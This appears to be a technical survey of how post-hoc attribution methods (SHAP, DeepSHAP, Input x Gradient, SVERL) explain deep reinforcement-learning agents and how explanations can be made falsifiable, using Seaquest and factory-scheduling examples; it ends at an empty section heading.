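# Falsifiability and verification of post-hoc explanations for deep reinforcement learning agents

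## Reinforcement-learning agents, post-hoc explanations and falsifiable claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. When a deep neural network chooses the actions, its designers cannot read the reasons for them from the network's many numerical weights. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a trained agent's decisions after the fact, often by giving each input a number for its share in the decision. People then turn those numbers into claims about the agent, such as "it produced this item because stock was low". Such a claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be false, and verification means checking whether it is true.

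### Agents, rewards and action scores

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich introduce reinforcement learning with the example of a caller looking for phone reception. The caller walks around and watches the signal indicator. Each reading shows how good the signal is at the current spot but not which way to go for a better one, so the caller has to explore.

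In reinforcement learning, the caller's position is the *state*, a step in some direction is an *action*, and the signal strength after the step is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the first reward adds about 0.35 to the return.

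A *value function* gives the agent's expected return. The state value, V(s), is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A corridor without signal gives the caller no reward, but its value is high if there is a window at the far end.

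For large problems, a neural network has to estimate these quantities. The network receives the state as a list of features (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). These are usually pixels in a video game and might be stock levels and open orders in a factory. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a common design, the deep Q-network, which takes in a state and outputs a Q-value for every action at once. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. Other agents learn the policy directly. Their network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and a further formula turns the logits into probabilities. In both cases, the *action score* is the network's output for one action, before the scores become a choice or a set of probabilities.

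### Explanations produced after training

Some agents need no separate explanation because their designers gave the policy a readable form, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Saulières calls this kind of explanation *intrinsic*. A *post-hoc* explanation comes after the learning phase and explains the trained agent as it is. A *local* explanation accounts for a single choice in a single state, while a *global* one describes the whole policy. These distinctions recur throughout the literature, but researchers have not agreed on a standard classification, and Saulières proposes a new one after reviewing more than 250 papers.

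Attribution methods give local, post-hoc explanations. An *attribution* is the number that a method assigns to one input feature for one output of the agent. For example, if a factory agent scores the action "make item A" at 3.2, a method might assign +1.8 to the stock of A, +0.3 to the open orders and −0.4 to the stock of item B. According to the method, the stock of A and the open orders raised the score, and the stock of B lowered it. When the features are pixels, researchers usually draw the attributions as a heat map over the image, called a *saliency map*.

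The attribution numbers are calculated from the network, but "The agent makes item A because A is running out" is an interpretation of them. Most listeners will take it to mean that the agent would have done something else with full shelves, which the attribution does not guarantee. Even if the score for A fell by the whole 1.8 once the shelves were full, the remaining 1.4 might still beat every other action. A factory manager may find the sentence plausible even if it is not faithful to what the network computes. So it is mainly the interpretation that needs testing, and it must be worded so that a test could show it to be false.

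### What a claim about an agent must rule out

The standard for such sentences comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. His lecture *Science* (Popper, 1957), on what separates science from pseudo-science, starts from a contrast that struck him in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have failed. Alfred Adler's psychology ran no such risk. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child both suffer from feelings of inferiority, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, the second that he dares to attempt the rescue.

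Popper could not think of any human behaviour that the theory would not fit. He came to see this as its weakness, though its admirers considered it a strength. He concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a confirmation counts only if the theory could have failed the test. A claim that survives such a test is *corroborated* but not proven, because a later test may still refute it.

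Popper thought that unfalsifiable ideas could still have value, and that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed that a single conflicting observation never refutes a theory by itself, since the measurement may be faulty. He also wanted researchers to agree beforehand on which observations would count against the theory. When an agent's policy picks actions by chance, one odd move refutes very little, so a claim about the agent's behavior has to include the rate at which it should take an action.

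In the Atari video game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made saliency maps for a deep Q-network playing the game. They wrote that in one map the agent had noticed a diver, but that the diver was "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps of deep reinforcement-learning agents. They single this one out as unfalsifiable because they see no clear way to refute a claim about an abstract concept such as misunderstanding.

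Their verdict is a little too sweeping, since a submarine that never fires at divers would refute "being shot at". The problem is the word "misunderstood". If the agent fires at a diver, we can say it mistook the diver for an enemy. If it holds its fire, we can say it recognised the diver this time. If it fires and then picks the diver up, we can say it corrected its mistake. Without a definition, the word fits all of these outcomes, just as inferiority fitted the behaviour of both men in Adler's case.

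*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) makes a more testable claim about Seaquest. The researchers generated artificial game frames that maximised the agent's Q-value for a chosen action. Many frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whichever action they chose, even though going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is that low. They inferred that the agent had not understood the importance of surfacing. "Understood" also describes a mental state, but this claim has a testable consequence: the agent should often run out of air. The researchers ran the agent several times and found that suffocation, rather than collision with enemies, was the major cause of death. If most deaths had come from collisions, that would have counted against the claim.

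The deaths in these runs support only the claim that the agent fails to surface in time, which is narrower than the inference. They do not establish why it fails, because an agent could respond correctly to low oxygen and still suffocate if it is bad at collecting divers. Surfacing without a diver also loses a life.

### From intuition to strong hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, apply Popper's demand for falsifiability to neural network research in general. They argue that researchers too often produced a striking picture or picked out a telling example, found that it made sense, and stopped there. Researchers who work this way assume, mostly without checking, that the method reflects meaningful properties of the network and that the example shown is typical of what it illustrates. Leavitt and Morcos use the bell curve as an example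 of how intuition can fail. In a thousand dimensions, almost all of its mass lies in a thin shell at some distance from the centre, whereas the one-dimensional curve, with most of its mass near the centre, would lead one to expect otherwise.

Leavitt and Morcos support the complaint with two case studies. The first concerns saliency maps, which are meant to help people understand a network. They cite one experiment in which people who saw the maps became no better at predicting the network's behaviour, and another in which people improved only weakly. The second concerns single neurons. One well-known study found a neuron in a text model that appeared to track the sentiment of a passage. When other researchers switched it off, the model's ability to label sentiment hardly changed, so the model could do without the neuron even though it responded to sentiment. Because this is a position paper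 with two chosen cases, it shows that intuition has misled the field but not how often.

They still treat intuition as the source of hypotheses, but they ask researchers to state a hypothesis that could fail, compare a compelling picture with a baseline, quantify the result, and test on people any method meant to inform people. They then grade four versions of a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond to one kind of thing, such as curves. The right-hand column of the table below applies their grades to the Seaquest agent, using illustrative counterparts that are not theirs.

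| Grade | Leavitt and Morcos, on neurons | Counterpart for the Seaquest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of network function. | Oxygen is central to how the agent plays. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. | If oxygen is important, the meter should receive a large attribution in some frames. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for top accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy. | If the agent needs the meter to surface in time, freezing the meter at "full" should cause more suffocations. |
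| Strong | Switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on patterns across neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage. | Lowering the displayed oxygen should raise the score for "up", and more so the emptier the tank. If the agent relies more on the number of divers on board, changing that number should move the score more. |

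The very weak version cannot be falsified because nobody has said what being a "foundation" would rule out. The weak version is testable, but confirming it means little without an estimate of how many selective neurons would appear by chance. Interpretations that rest on one saliency map are usually at this level. The average version adds an experiment and a predicted result. The strong version also predicts the size of the effect and includes a rival hypothesis with its own prediction, so the same experiments can support one hypothesis and count against the other.

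Leavitt and Morcos also claim that their strong version separates what is necessary for the network from what is sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because both of the strong version's experiments switch something off, and Leavitt and Morcos say that switching off single neurons cannot establish sufficiency. The grading does not depend on this claim.

### The demand restated in 2026

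In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language models. They want findings about a model's internal workings to count as an evaluation of the model, alongside its benchmark scores, and they hold that this requires claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs and slightly altered inputs lead to the same mechanism, and predictive if researchers can derive from it what the model will do in untested conditions.

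By this standard, Lee and colleagues see some improvement on the practice that Leavitt and Morcos criticised. Researchers who intervene on a network's internal parts state testable hypotheses more often than those who draw heat maps. But the interventions are still unreliable. Changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours, and a change that works on one input may fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which of them does.

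Lee and colleagues illustrate a related ambiguity with a translation model. Suppose that in the training texts every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a certain neuron is active whenever the model outputs the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron may represent "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it may represent "male", in which case it is not. More texts of the same kind will reproduce the finding but cannot distinguish these interpretations. Only an input that breaks the pattern can, so Lee and colleagues treat reproducibility as necessary but not sufficient.

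They also grade four families of methods, and none meets all their criteria. Concept bottleneck models, which route a decision through concepts that experts have labelled, pass the falsifiability criterion, get a "maybe" on reproducibility and fail on prediction. Probing, which trains a small classifier on a network's internal activity, passes only on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the rest. Sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into many candidate concepts, fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the rest. Attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights different parts of its input, fail every criterion. These grades are judgments, not measurements, and they don't cover reinforcement-learning agents or the attribution methods researchers apply to them. The doctor problem still applies to agents, and in a worse form.

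### Why sequential decisions are harder to explain

An image classifier works on pictures that somebody else collected, and its answers don't affect which pictures it sees next. Learning from labelled examples assumes a fixed distribution of inputs. In reinforcement learning, as Barto and Dietterich point out, the learner itself chooses the points it visits, so the agent's behaviour determines which features occur together in recordings of its play. For example, if a Seaquest agent lets its oxygen run low only when it has a diver on board, low oxygen and a diver on board will always coincide in its recorded games, and more recordings won't show which of them makes it surface. Somebody has to construct a state with low oxygen and no diver to find out. But the network may have had little or no training on such states, so a strange response could reflect the unfamiliar input rather than what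 the network computes in ordinary play.

Delayed effects cause a different difficulty. Atrey and colleagues stress that the effects of an agent's actions can interact over long periods, whereas a classifier only maps an image to a label. If a submarine runs out of oxygen, the mistake may have happened dozens of moves earlier, and by the last frame no action may be able to save it. In that case, a saliency map of the last frame explains a choice that no longer made a difference. Researchers nevertheless use such maps to support claims about "aiming" or "preparing", which are patterns of behaviour over many frames. To make such a claim testable, they have to specify the stretch of play it covers and what the agent should do during it.

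Reinforcement learning usually has no equivalent of the correct label on an image, because a reward measures how well the agent did without identifying a better action. Researchers also cannot safely extend an explanation from one frame to similar-looking frames. Zahavy and colleagues note that in Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine has collected a diver, which determines whether surfacing refills the air or loses a life.

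## How SHAP, DeepSHAP and Input x Gradient attribute a decision to its inputs

SHAP, DeepSHAP and Input x Gradient calculate attributions from a trained network, one state and one action score. They do this in different ways and can give the same feature opposite signs. An example with two features shows how this can happen.

The example comes from a factory. Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, study an agent that decides which of eight products a German manufacturer of household appliances should make next. The products wait in a buffer store until final assembly needs them. The agent's reward includes a penalty for *criticality*, which is a product's demand over the next 24 hours divided by the time its stock will last. Suppose that an agent's score for making a product is simply this ratio:

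f = demand / stock

A real network computes something more complicated than this example. In the state to be explained, demand is 0.2 and stock is 0.2, so the score is 1. Fischer and colleagues recorded similar values, such as a demand of 0.175 and a stock of 0.200 for product 8. The *baseline* is a calmer state with a demand of 0.1 and a stock of 0.5, where the score is 0.2. The attribution method must split the 0.8 difference in score between the two inputs, demand and stock.

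### Shapley values

One approach is to change the features one at a time. Raising demand from 0.1 to 0.2 while the stock stays at 0.5 lifts the score from 0.2 to 0.4, so demand contributes 0.2. Lowering the stock to 0.2 then adds the remaining 0.6. In the opposite order, stock contributes 0.3 and demand 0.5. The order matters because extra demand raises the ratio more when the stock is low.

Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in 1953 for players sharing the winnings of a joint game. He averaged each player's contribution over all possible orderings of the players. With the inputs as players, demand gets (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35 and stock gets (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45, which add up to 0.8.

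For n features, let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are "present", meaning that they have their actual values. Such a set is a *coalition*. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example, v is 0.2 with no feature present, 0.4 with demand alone, 0.5 with stock alone and 1 with both, and every share is 1/2.

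Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference between the score with all features present and the score with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two games, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

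Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline the proof. Any game is a sum of simple games, in each of which a group of features adds a certain amount together and nothing if one of them is missing. Symmetry, efficiency and the dummy axiom require an equal split within the group, and additivity makes each feature's attribution the sum of its shares. In the example, demand adds 0.2 alone and stock adds 0.3 alone. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both change, so each gets half of it.

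The axioms do not specify what v(S) means when a feature is "absent". A network needs a number for every input, so a feature cannot simply be left out the way a player can sit out a game. The user of the method has to choose a definition, and the proof of uniqueness applies only after that choice.

### SHAP and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, carried Shapley values over to a broad class of explanation methods under the name SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". Methods in this class replace the network, for one particular input, with a simple sum:

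g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent, and φ₀ is the score with no feature present. Lundberg and Lee require three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the sum equals the network's output when all features are present. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution does not fall. Within this class, only Shapley values have all three properties.

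In the factory example, g = 0.2 + 0.35 z(demand) + 0.45 z(stock). With both features present, this gives the correct score of 1. With demand alone, it gives 0.55, but the true score is 0.4. The sum is exact when all or none of the features are present, but it can be wrong for the coalitions in between because it has no term for the interaction between demand and stock.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. The scheduling agent's state has 33 features: three for the demand and stock of each of the eight products, eight that record which product came last, and the fill level of the buffer. That makes 2³³ coalitions, or about 8.6 billion. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates the values from a sample. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps for an agent:

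1. Draw a number of coalitions at random, each a string of ones and zeros.
2. For each coalition, build an input in which the present features keep their actual values and the absent ones take values from the *background data*, a set of states recorded earlier.
3. Run the network on each of these inputs and note the output.
4. Fit the sum g to these outputs by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the SHAP values.

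The weight of a coalition with |z| present features is (n − 1) / [C(n, |z|) × |z| × (n − |z|)], where C(n, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With 33 features, a coalition of one feature weighs about 300 million times as much as a coalition of 16. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must match both exactly.

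In the factory example, this recovers the Shapley values. The two coefficients must add up to 0.8, but the coalitions with one feature give 0.2 for demand and 0.3 for stock, which is 0.3 too little. Because both coalitions have the same weight, least squares adds 0.15 to each value, giving 0.35 for demand and 0.45 for stock. If only some coalitions are sampled, the result is an estimate. It also depends on the background data, though Engelhardt and colleagues found that modest amounts are enough.

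### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

KernelSHAP needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any model, but it has to run the model many times. DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, the method DeepSHAP builds on.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the actual input and on a baseline, called the reference, and compares each neuron's activation in the two runs. It then works backwards from the output and calculates a *multiplier* for each connection. To get the multiplier, it takes the amount that one neuron's change in activation between the runs contributes to the next neuron's change, and divides it by the first neuron's change. A multiplier is like a slope measured over the whole distance between baseline and input instead of at a single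 point.

In a linear layer, the multiplier is the connection's weight. For a non-linear step with one input, the *Rescale rule* sets the multiplier to the change in the output divided by the change in the input. A chain rule then combines the layers by multiplying the multipliers along each path from a feature to the output and adding up the results. The feature's attribution is this total multiplied by the feature's difference from the baseline.

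The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) makes a good test. ReLU is a common building block of networks that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, a condition known as *saturation*. Take x = 2 and a baseline of 0:

- 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 as x rises by 2, so the multiplier is −1.
- The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0 while its input falls by 2, so the multiplier is 0.5.
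- The last step subtracts the ReLU's output from 1, so the multiplier is −1.

The product is 0.5. Multiplied by the difference of 2, it gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

DeepLIFT does not always reproduce Shapley values. Suppose a score equals the smaller of the demand for a product and the free space in the buffer. Demand is 3, free space is 2, and both baselines are zero. Neither feature can raise the score without the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1. When a network computes the minimum as demand − ReLU(demand − space), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 2 to free space and nothing to demand. Shrikumar and colleagues point out this weakness and propose the RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. The example also conflicts with Sarpong and Commey's description of DeepSHAP as an extension of the Rescale rule that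 is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, because the network in the example uses only linear steps and a ReLU.

Lundberg and Lee adapt DeepLIFT into DeepSHAP by calculating SHAP values for small components of the network, converting them into multipliers and passing these backwards as DeepLIFT does. They use the average input as the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues had suggested an alternative for DeepLIFT, computing attributions against several baselines and averaging the results. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe DeepSHAP as combining multipliers over a distribution of baselines.

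Computing Shapley values against the average background state can rank features differently from computing them against each background state and averaging the results. Suppose the background data contain two states, both with a demand of 0.1, one with a stock of 0.8 and the other with a stock of 0.2. Their average has a stock of 0.5, which is the baseline used so far, and gives exact Shapley values of 0.35 for demand and 0.45 for stock. Against the well-stocked state alone, the values are 0.31 for demand and 0.56 for stock. Against the other state, they are 0.50 for demand and 0 for stock, which is 0 because the stock is the same as in the state being explained. These results average 0.41 for demand and 0.28 for stock. Demand is therefore the more important feature when the results are averaged, whereas stock is more important when the states are averaged, although both calculations use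 the same function and background data.

### Input x Gradient

Input x Gradient needs no background data. It multiplies each input by the partial derivative of the score, which is the slope of the score when only that input changes:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the factory example, the slope for demand is 1 / stock = 5, so its attribution is 5 × 0.2 = +1.0. The slope for stock is −demand / stock² = −5, so its attribution is −5 × 0.2 = −1.0. The attributions add up to zero, not to the score of 1 or the change of 0.8. According to Sarpong and Commey, the attributions add up to a difference in the score only if the function is linear.

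Shrikumar and colleagues note that Input x Gradient has an implicit baseline of all zeros, although the user doesn't choose one. The method approximates how much the score changes as the input moves from zero to its actual value, assuming a constant slope. This interpretation fails for demand / stock, which is undefined at zero stock. A local interpretation works better. If an input grows by one per cent, the score changes by about one per cent of that input's attribution. For example, raising the stock from 0.2 to 0.202 lowers the score by 0.0099, close to the 0.01 that an attribution of −1.0 implies.

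Input x Gradient multiplies the gradient by the input, so any input equal to zero gets an attribution of zero, however sensitive the network's output is to it. For example, if the score is 3 − 2 × stock, Input x Gradient gives stock an attribution of −1 when stock is 0.5. When the shelves are empty and the product is most urgent, it gives 0, whereas the Shapley value with a baseline stock of 0.5 is +1.

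Many of the scheduling agent's inputs are zero, and Input x Gradient always gives these an attribution of zero. For example, the agent receives the last product as a *one-hot code* of eight entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. If product 5 came last, Input x Gradient can attribute the decision to that fact, but not to the fact that product 8 did not come last. DeepSHAP can attribute it to both, because the entry for product 8 may be 1 in the background data. Input x Gradient also gives zero attribution to the demand for a product when there is none, even though the agent may well pass over the product for that reason.

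Saturation also produces zero attributions. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses this function to show that plain gradients violate an axiom called *sensitivity*, which requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) extends the argument to Input x Gradient, which gives 2 × 0 = 0, while DeepLIFT gives 1.

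Input x Gradient cannot detect gradient saturation, because multiplying a slope of zero by the input gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues say directly that the method does not address saturation. Fischer and colleagues mistakenly call the ability to detect saturation "a huge benefit" of Input x Gradient over the plain gradient. The method also fails when the curve is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output is 0.993 higher than at a baseline of 0, but the slope and the Input x Gradient attribution are both 0.034.

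A value near zero in an Input x Gradient attribution table may mean that the network ignores the feature, that the score has levelled off, or that the input itself is close to zero. Readers need more than Input x Gradient to distinguish these cases.

### Why low stock gets opposite signs

For the same state and the same function, the low stock gets a Shapley value of +0.45 and an Input x Gradient value of −1.0. Both values are correct, and both fit an agent that makes a product when its stock is low. The Shapley value compares the actual stock of 0.2 with a typical stock of 0.5, and it is positive because the lower stock raises the score. Input x Gradient multiplies the stock by the local slope. The slope is negative because more stock would lower the score, and the stock is positive, so the result is negative.

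Fischer and colleagues adopt the rule that a positive Input x Gradient value raises the chance of an action and a negative one lowers it. In the example, this rule would mean that a stock of only 0.2 counts against making the product, which is false when compared with a stock of 0.5. For inputs that cannot be negative, the sign only shows whether the score would rise or fall if the input grew slightly.

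Changing the background, like changing the method, can reverse the sign. Suppose the background comes from a busy week in which demand and stock were both 0.1. A stock of 0.2 is then comparatively high, and its Shapley value is −0.75.

| Method | Baseline | Demand | Stock | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | demand 0.1, stock 0.5 | +0.35 | +0.45 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values, averaged over two states | demand 0.1, stock 0.8 and 0.2 | +0.41 | +0.28 | 0.69 |
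| Shapley values | demand 0.1, stock 0.1 | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | demand 0.1, stock 0.5 | +0.31 | +0.49 | 0.80 |
| Input x Gradient | none chosen | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Its attributions sum to the full change of 0.8, as the Shapley values for the same baseline do, but it divides that change slightly differently, so attributions can differ between methods even when the baseline is the same.

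The explanation "The agent makes this product because stock is low" is therefore too vague to test. A testable version is "with a stock of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the score would have been lower". Setting the stock to 0.5 and leaving demand at 0.2 lowers the score from 1 to 0.4, so the claim passes this test, whereas a rise in the score would have refuted it.

The score drops by 0.6. If demand had been at its baseline of 0.1, the same change in stock would have lowered the score by 0.3. The Shapley value, 0.45, is the average of these two effects, and in this example neither experiment produces it. A failed prediction of a 0.45 drop would not count against SHAP, because the prediction misreads the attribution. A claim about the size of the drop has to specify the new stock value and the values of the other features at the time.

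### Impossible states

KernelSHAP fills in absent features without checking whether they fit the present ones. Suppose product 5 came last in the actual state and product 8 came last in the background state. If the coalition contains the entry for product 5 but not product 8, the network receives an input in which both products came last. If it contains the entry for product 8 but not product 5, the network receives an input in which no product came last. Only two of the four combinations of these entries describe a state that can occur.

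Demand and stock are similarly linked. The scheduling agent receives net demand figures, which exclude whatever the buffer can already supply. If the stock of a product will last longer than 24 hours, its net demand for the next 24 hours is zero. A coalition that takes high demand from the actual state and a full stock from the background therefore combines two values that cannot occur together.

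The network's outputs for such unfamiliar inputs may be arbitrary, but they still affect the attributions. Sarpong and Commey report an attack that exploits this, in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. The model's explanations then did not reveal the discrimination.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute a few unrealistic points in their SHAP plots to dependence between features. But a SHAP value that looks reasonable may also be an average over impossible states, so the problem may not be visible in a plot.

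The other methods avoid these mixtures but have related problems. DeepSHAP runs the network on the actual state and on its baselines. If the baseline is the average input, it may have 0.6 in the entry for product 5 and 0.4 in the entry for product 8, which is as impossible as two products both coming last. Input x Gradient uses only the actual state, but its gradient measures how the output would change if the entry for product 5 were slightly below 1, a change that has no meaning in the factory.

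Treating the eight entries as one feature solves the problem for the last product, because all eight then come from the same state. Grouping demand with stock would also remove that conflict, but the attribution would no longer show how much each contributed, which is usually what people want to know.

### Marginal and conditional removal

*Conditional* removal instead fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. For example, if demand is present and high, the missing stock value comes from high-demand states, where stock is usually low. The value v(S) is then the expected value of f(X) given that the features in S have their actual values. *Marginal* removal, which Sarpong and Commey also call interventional, keeps the features in S fixed and averages f over background values of the others, regardless of the values in S. The two methods are guaranteed to agree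 only if the features are independent.

The name SHAP is used for both conditional and marginal feature removal. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee first defined the value function v by conditioning on the observed features. They then proposed assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which turns conditional removal into marginal removal. KernelSHAP uses marginal removal by default.

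Suppose a factory has only two equally common states: low stock with high demand, and high stock with low demand. A network ignores demand and gives a score of 1 when stock is low and 0 when it is high. Its average score is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain in the low-stock state.

With marginal removal, stock gets 0.5 and demand gets 0. With conditional removal, high demand implies that stock is low and the score is 1. Demand is then as informative as stock, so each gets 0.25. The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it covers only features that never change v, and under conditional removal demand changes v even though the network never uses it.

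The marginal result is the right one for the claim that the network uses demand, because changing the demand input alone would leave the score unchanged. The conditional result fits a different claim, that knowing the demand helps someone predict the score. Changing only the demand input would therefore refute the first claim but not the second.

Suppose a second network ignores stock and gives a score of 1 when demand is high. It gives the same score as the first network in both states that can occur. Marginal removal credits demand in the second network and stock in the first, while conditional removal gives both networks the same attributions. The networks differ only in impossible states, so we can only distinguish them with an input that breaks the usual pattern, as with the "doctor" neuron.

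Researchers disagree about which kind of removal to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal removal for almost all purposes, because conditional removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional removal in risk management, because marginal removal tests the model on inputs that never occur and can produce implausibly large attributions. Conditional removal also requires an estimate of how all the features depend on each other, and that estimate can be wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value is not fully specified until the researcher says how features were removed. In a ten-item reporting checklist, they ask researchers to report this along with the baseline and the exact output.

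If an agent makes a product "because stock was low", anyone describing what it would have done with more stock must also specify whether net demand changes. In the example, changing only the stock input from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a score of 0.4. Filling the actual shelves also reduces net demand, and if net demand falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.2.

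## Which output is explained: the action, the return or the value estimate

The factory example split up the agent's score for making one product. The same calculation can split up the probability of an action, the network's estimate of the return, or the return the agent actually earns. A feature can matter a great deal to one of these numbers and not at all to another, so nobody can test the claim that "stock mattered" without knowing which number it refers to.

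### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL to keep these quantities apart. The extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), names three targets and sets up a separate Shapley game for each. The players are always the features of a state s. The games differ in v(C), the value of a coalition C of known features:

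- *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. Here v(C) is the average probability of a over all states that match s on the features in C, weighted by how often the agent visits each state.
- *Outcomes* are the consequences of the agent's actions, for which SVERL uses the expected return. Here v(C) is the expected return from s if the agent knows only the features in C whenever it is in s. It acts there with the averaged probabilities from the behaviour game and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
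- *Predictions* are estimates of the return, made by the agent's network or by an observer. Here v(C) is the average estimate over the matching states, and the agent's behaviour stays the same.

All three games use conditional removal. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among policies that use only the features in C, the averaged policy has the smallest mean squared difference from the original. Shapley's axioms determine the attributions within each game, but not which game a user should choose.

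One of their examples is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. A left turn at the first junction also leads to the destination by an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Each action costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The table shows the attributions for the sign's direction, which are the same as those for its distance.

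| Sign | Probability of the turn taken | Expected return | Estimate of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, a car without either feature turns right with probability 0.5. Either feature alone raises this to 1, so each gets half of the 0.5 gain. The return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so neither feature gets any credit for it. The average value estimate over both junctions is 8.5, and the sign lowers it to 8, so each feature gets −0.25. The claim that the sign's direction mattered is therefore true of the turn but false of the return, because covering the sign could change the car's route but not the route's length.

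A feature can also contribute to the return but not to the value estimate, or contribute to the two in opposite directions. In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the value estimate is 0 in every state and every square has zero attribution for it. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two squares have the highest attributions for the return, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, one clue has a positive attribution for the agent's next guess and for its return, because it narrows the possible codes to two. The same clue has a negative attribution for the value estimate, because a different clue would have left only one code.

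In the road-sign example, Beechey and colleagues describe a car that follows the arrow and does not use the distance, yet the distance gets half the credit for the turn. The two features always occur in the same pairs, like demand and stock in the two-state factory, so conditional removal credits both. Marginal removal would give the direction 0.5 and the distance 0. Beechey and colleagues allow marginal removal but prefer conditional removal, partly to avoid impossible states and partly because neural networks seldom ignore an input completely. A positive behaviour attribution in SVERL is therefore not enough to show that the car used the distance.

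### Mistaken targets in earlier work

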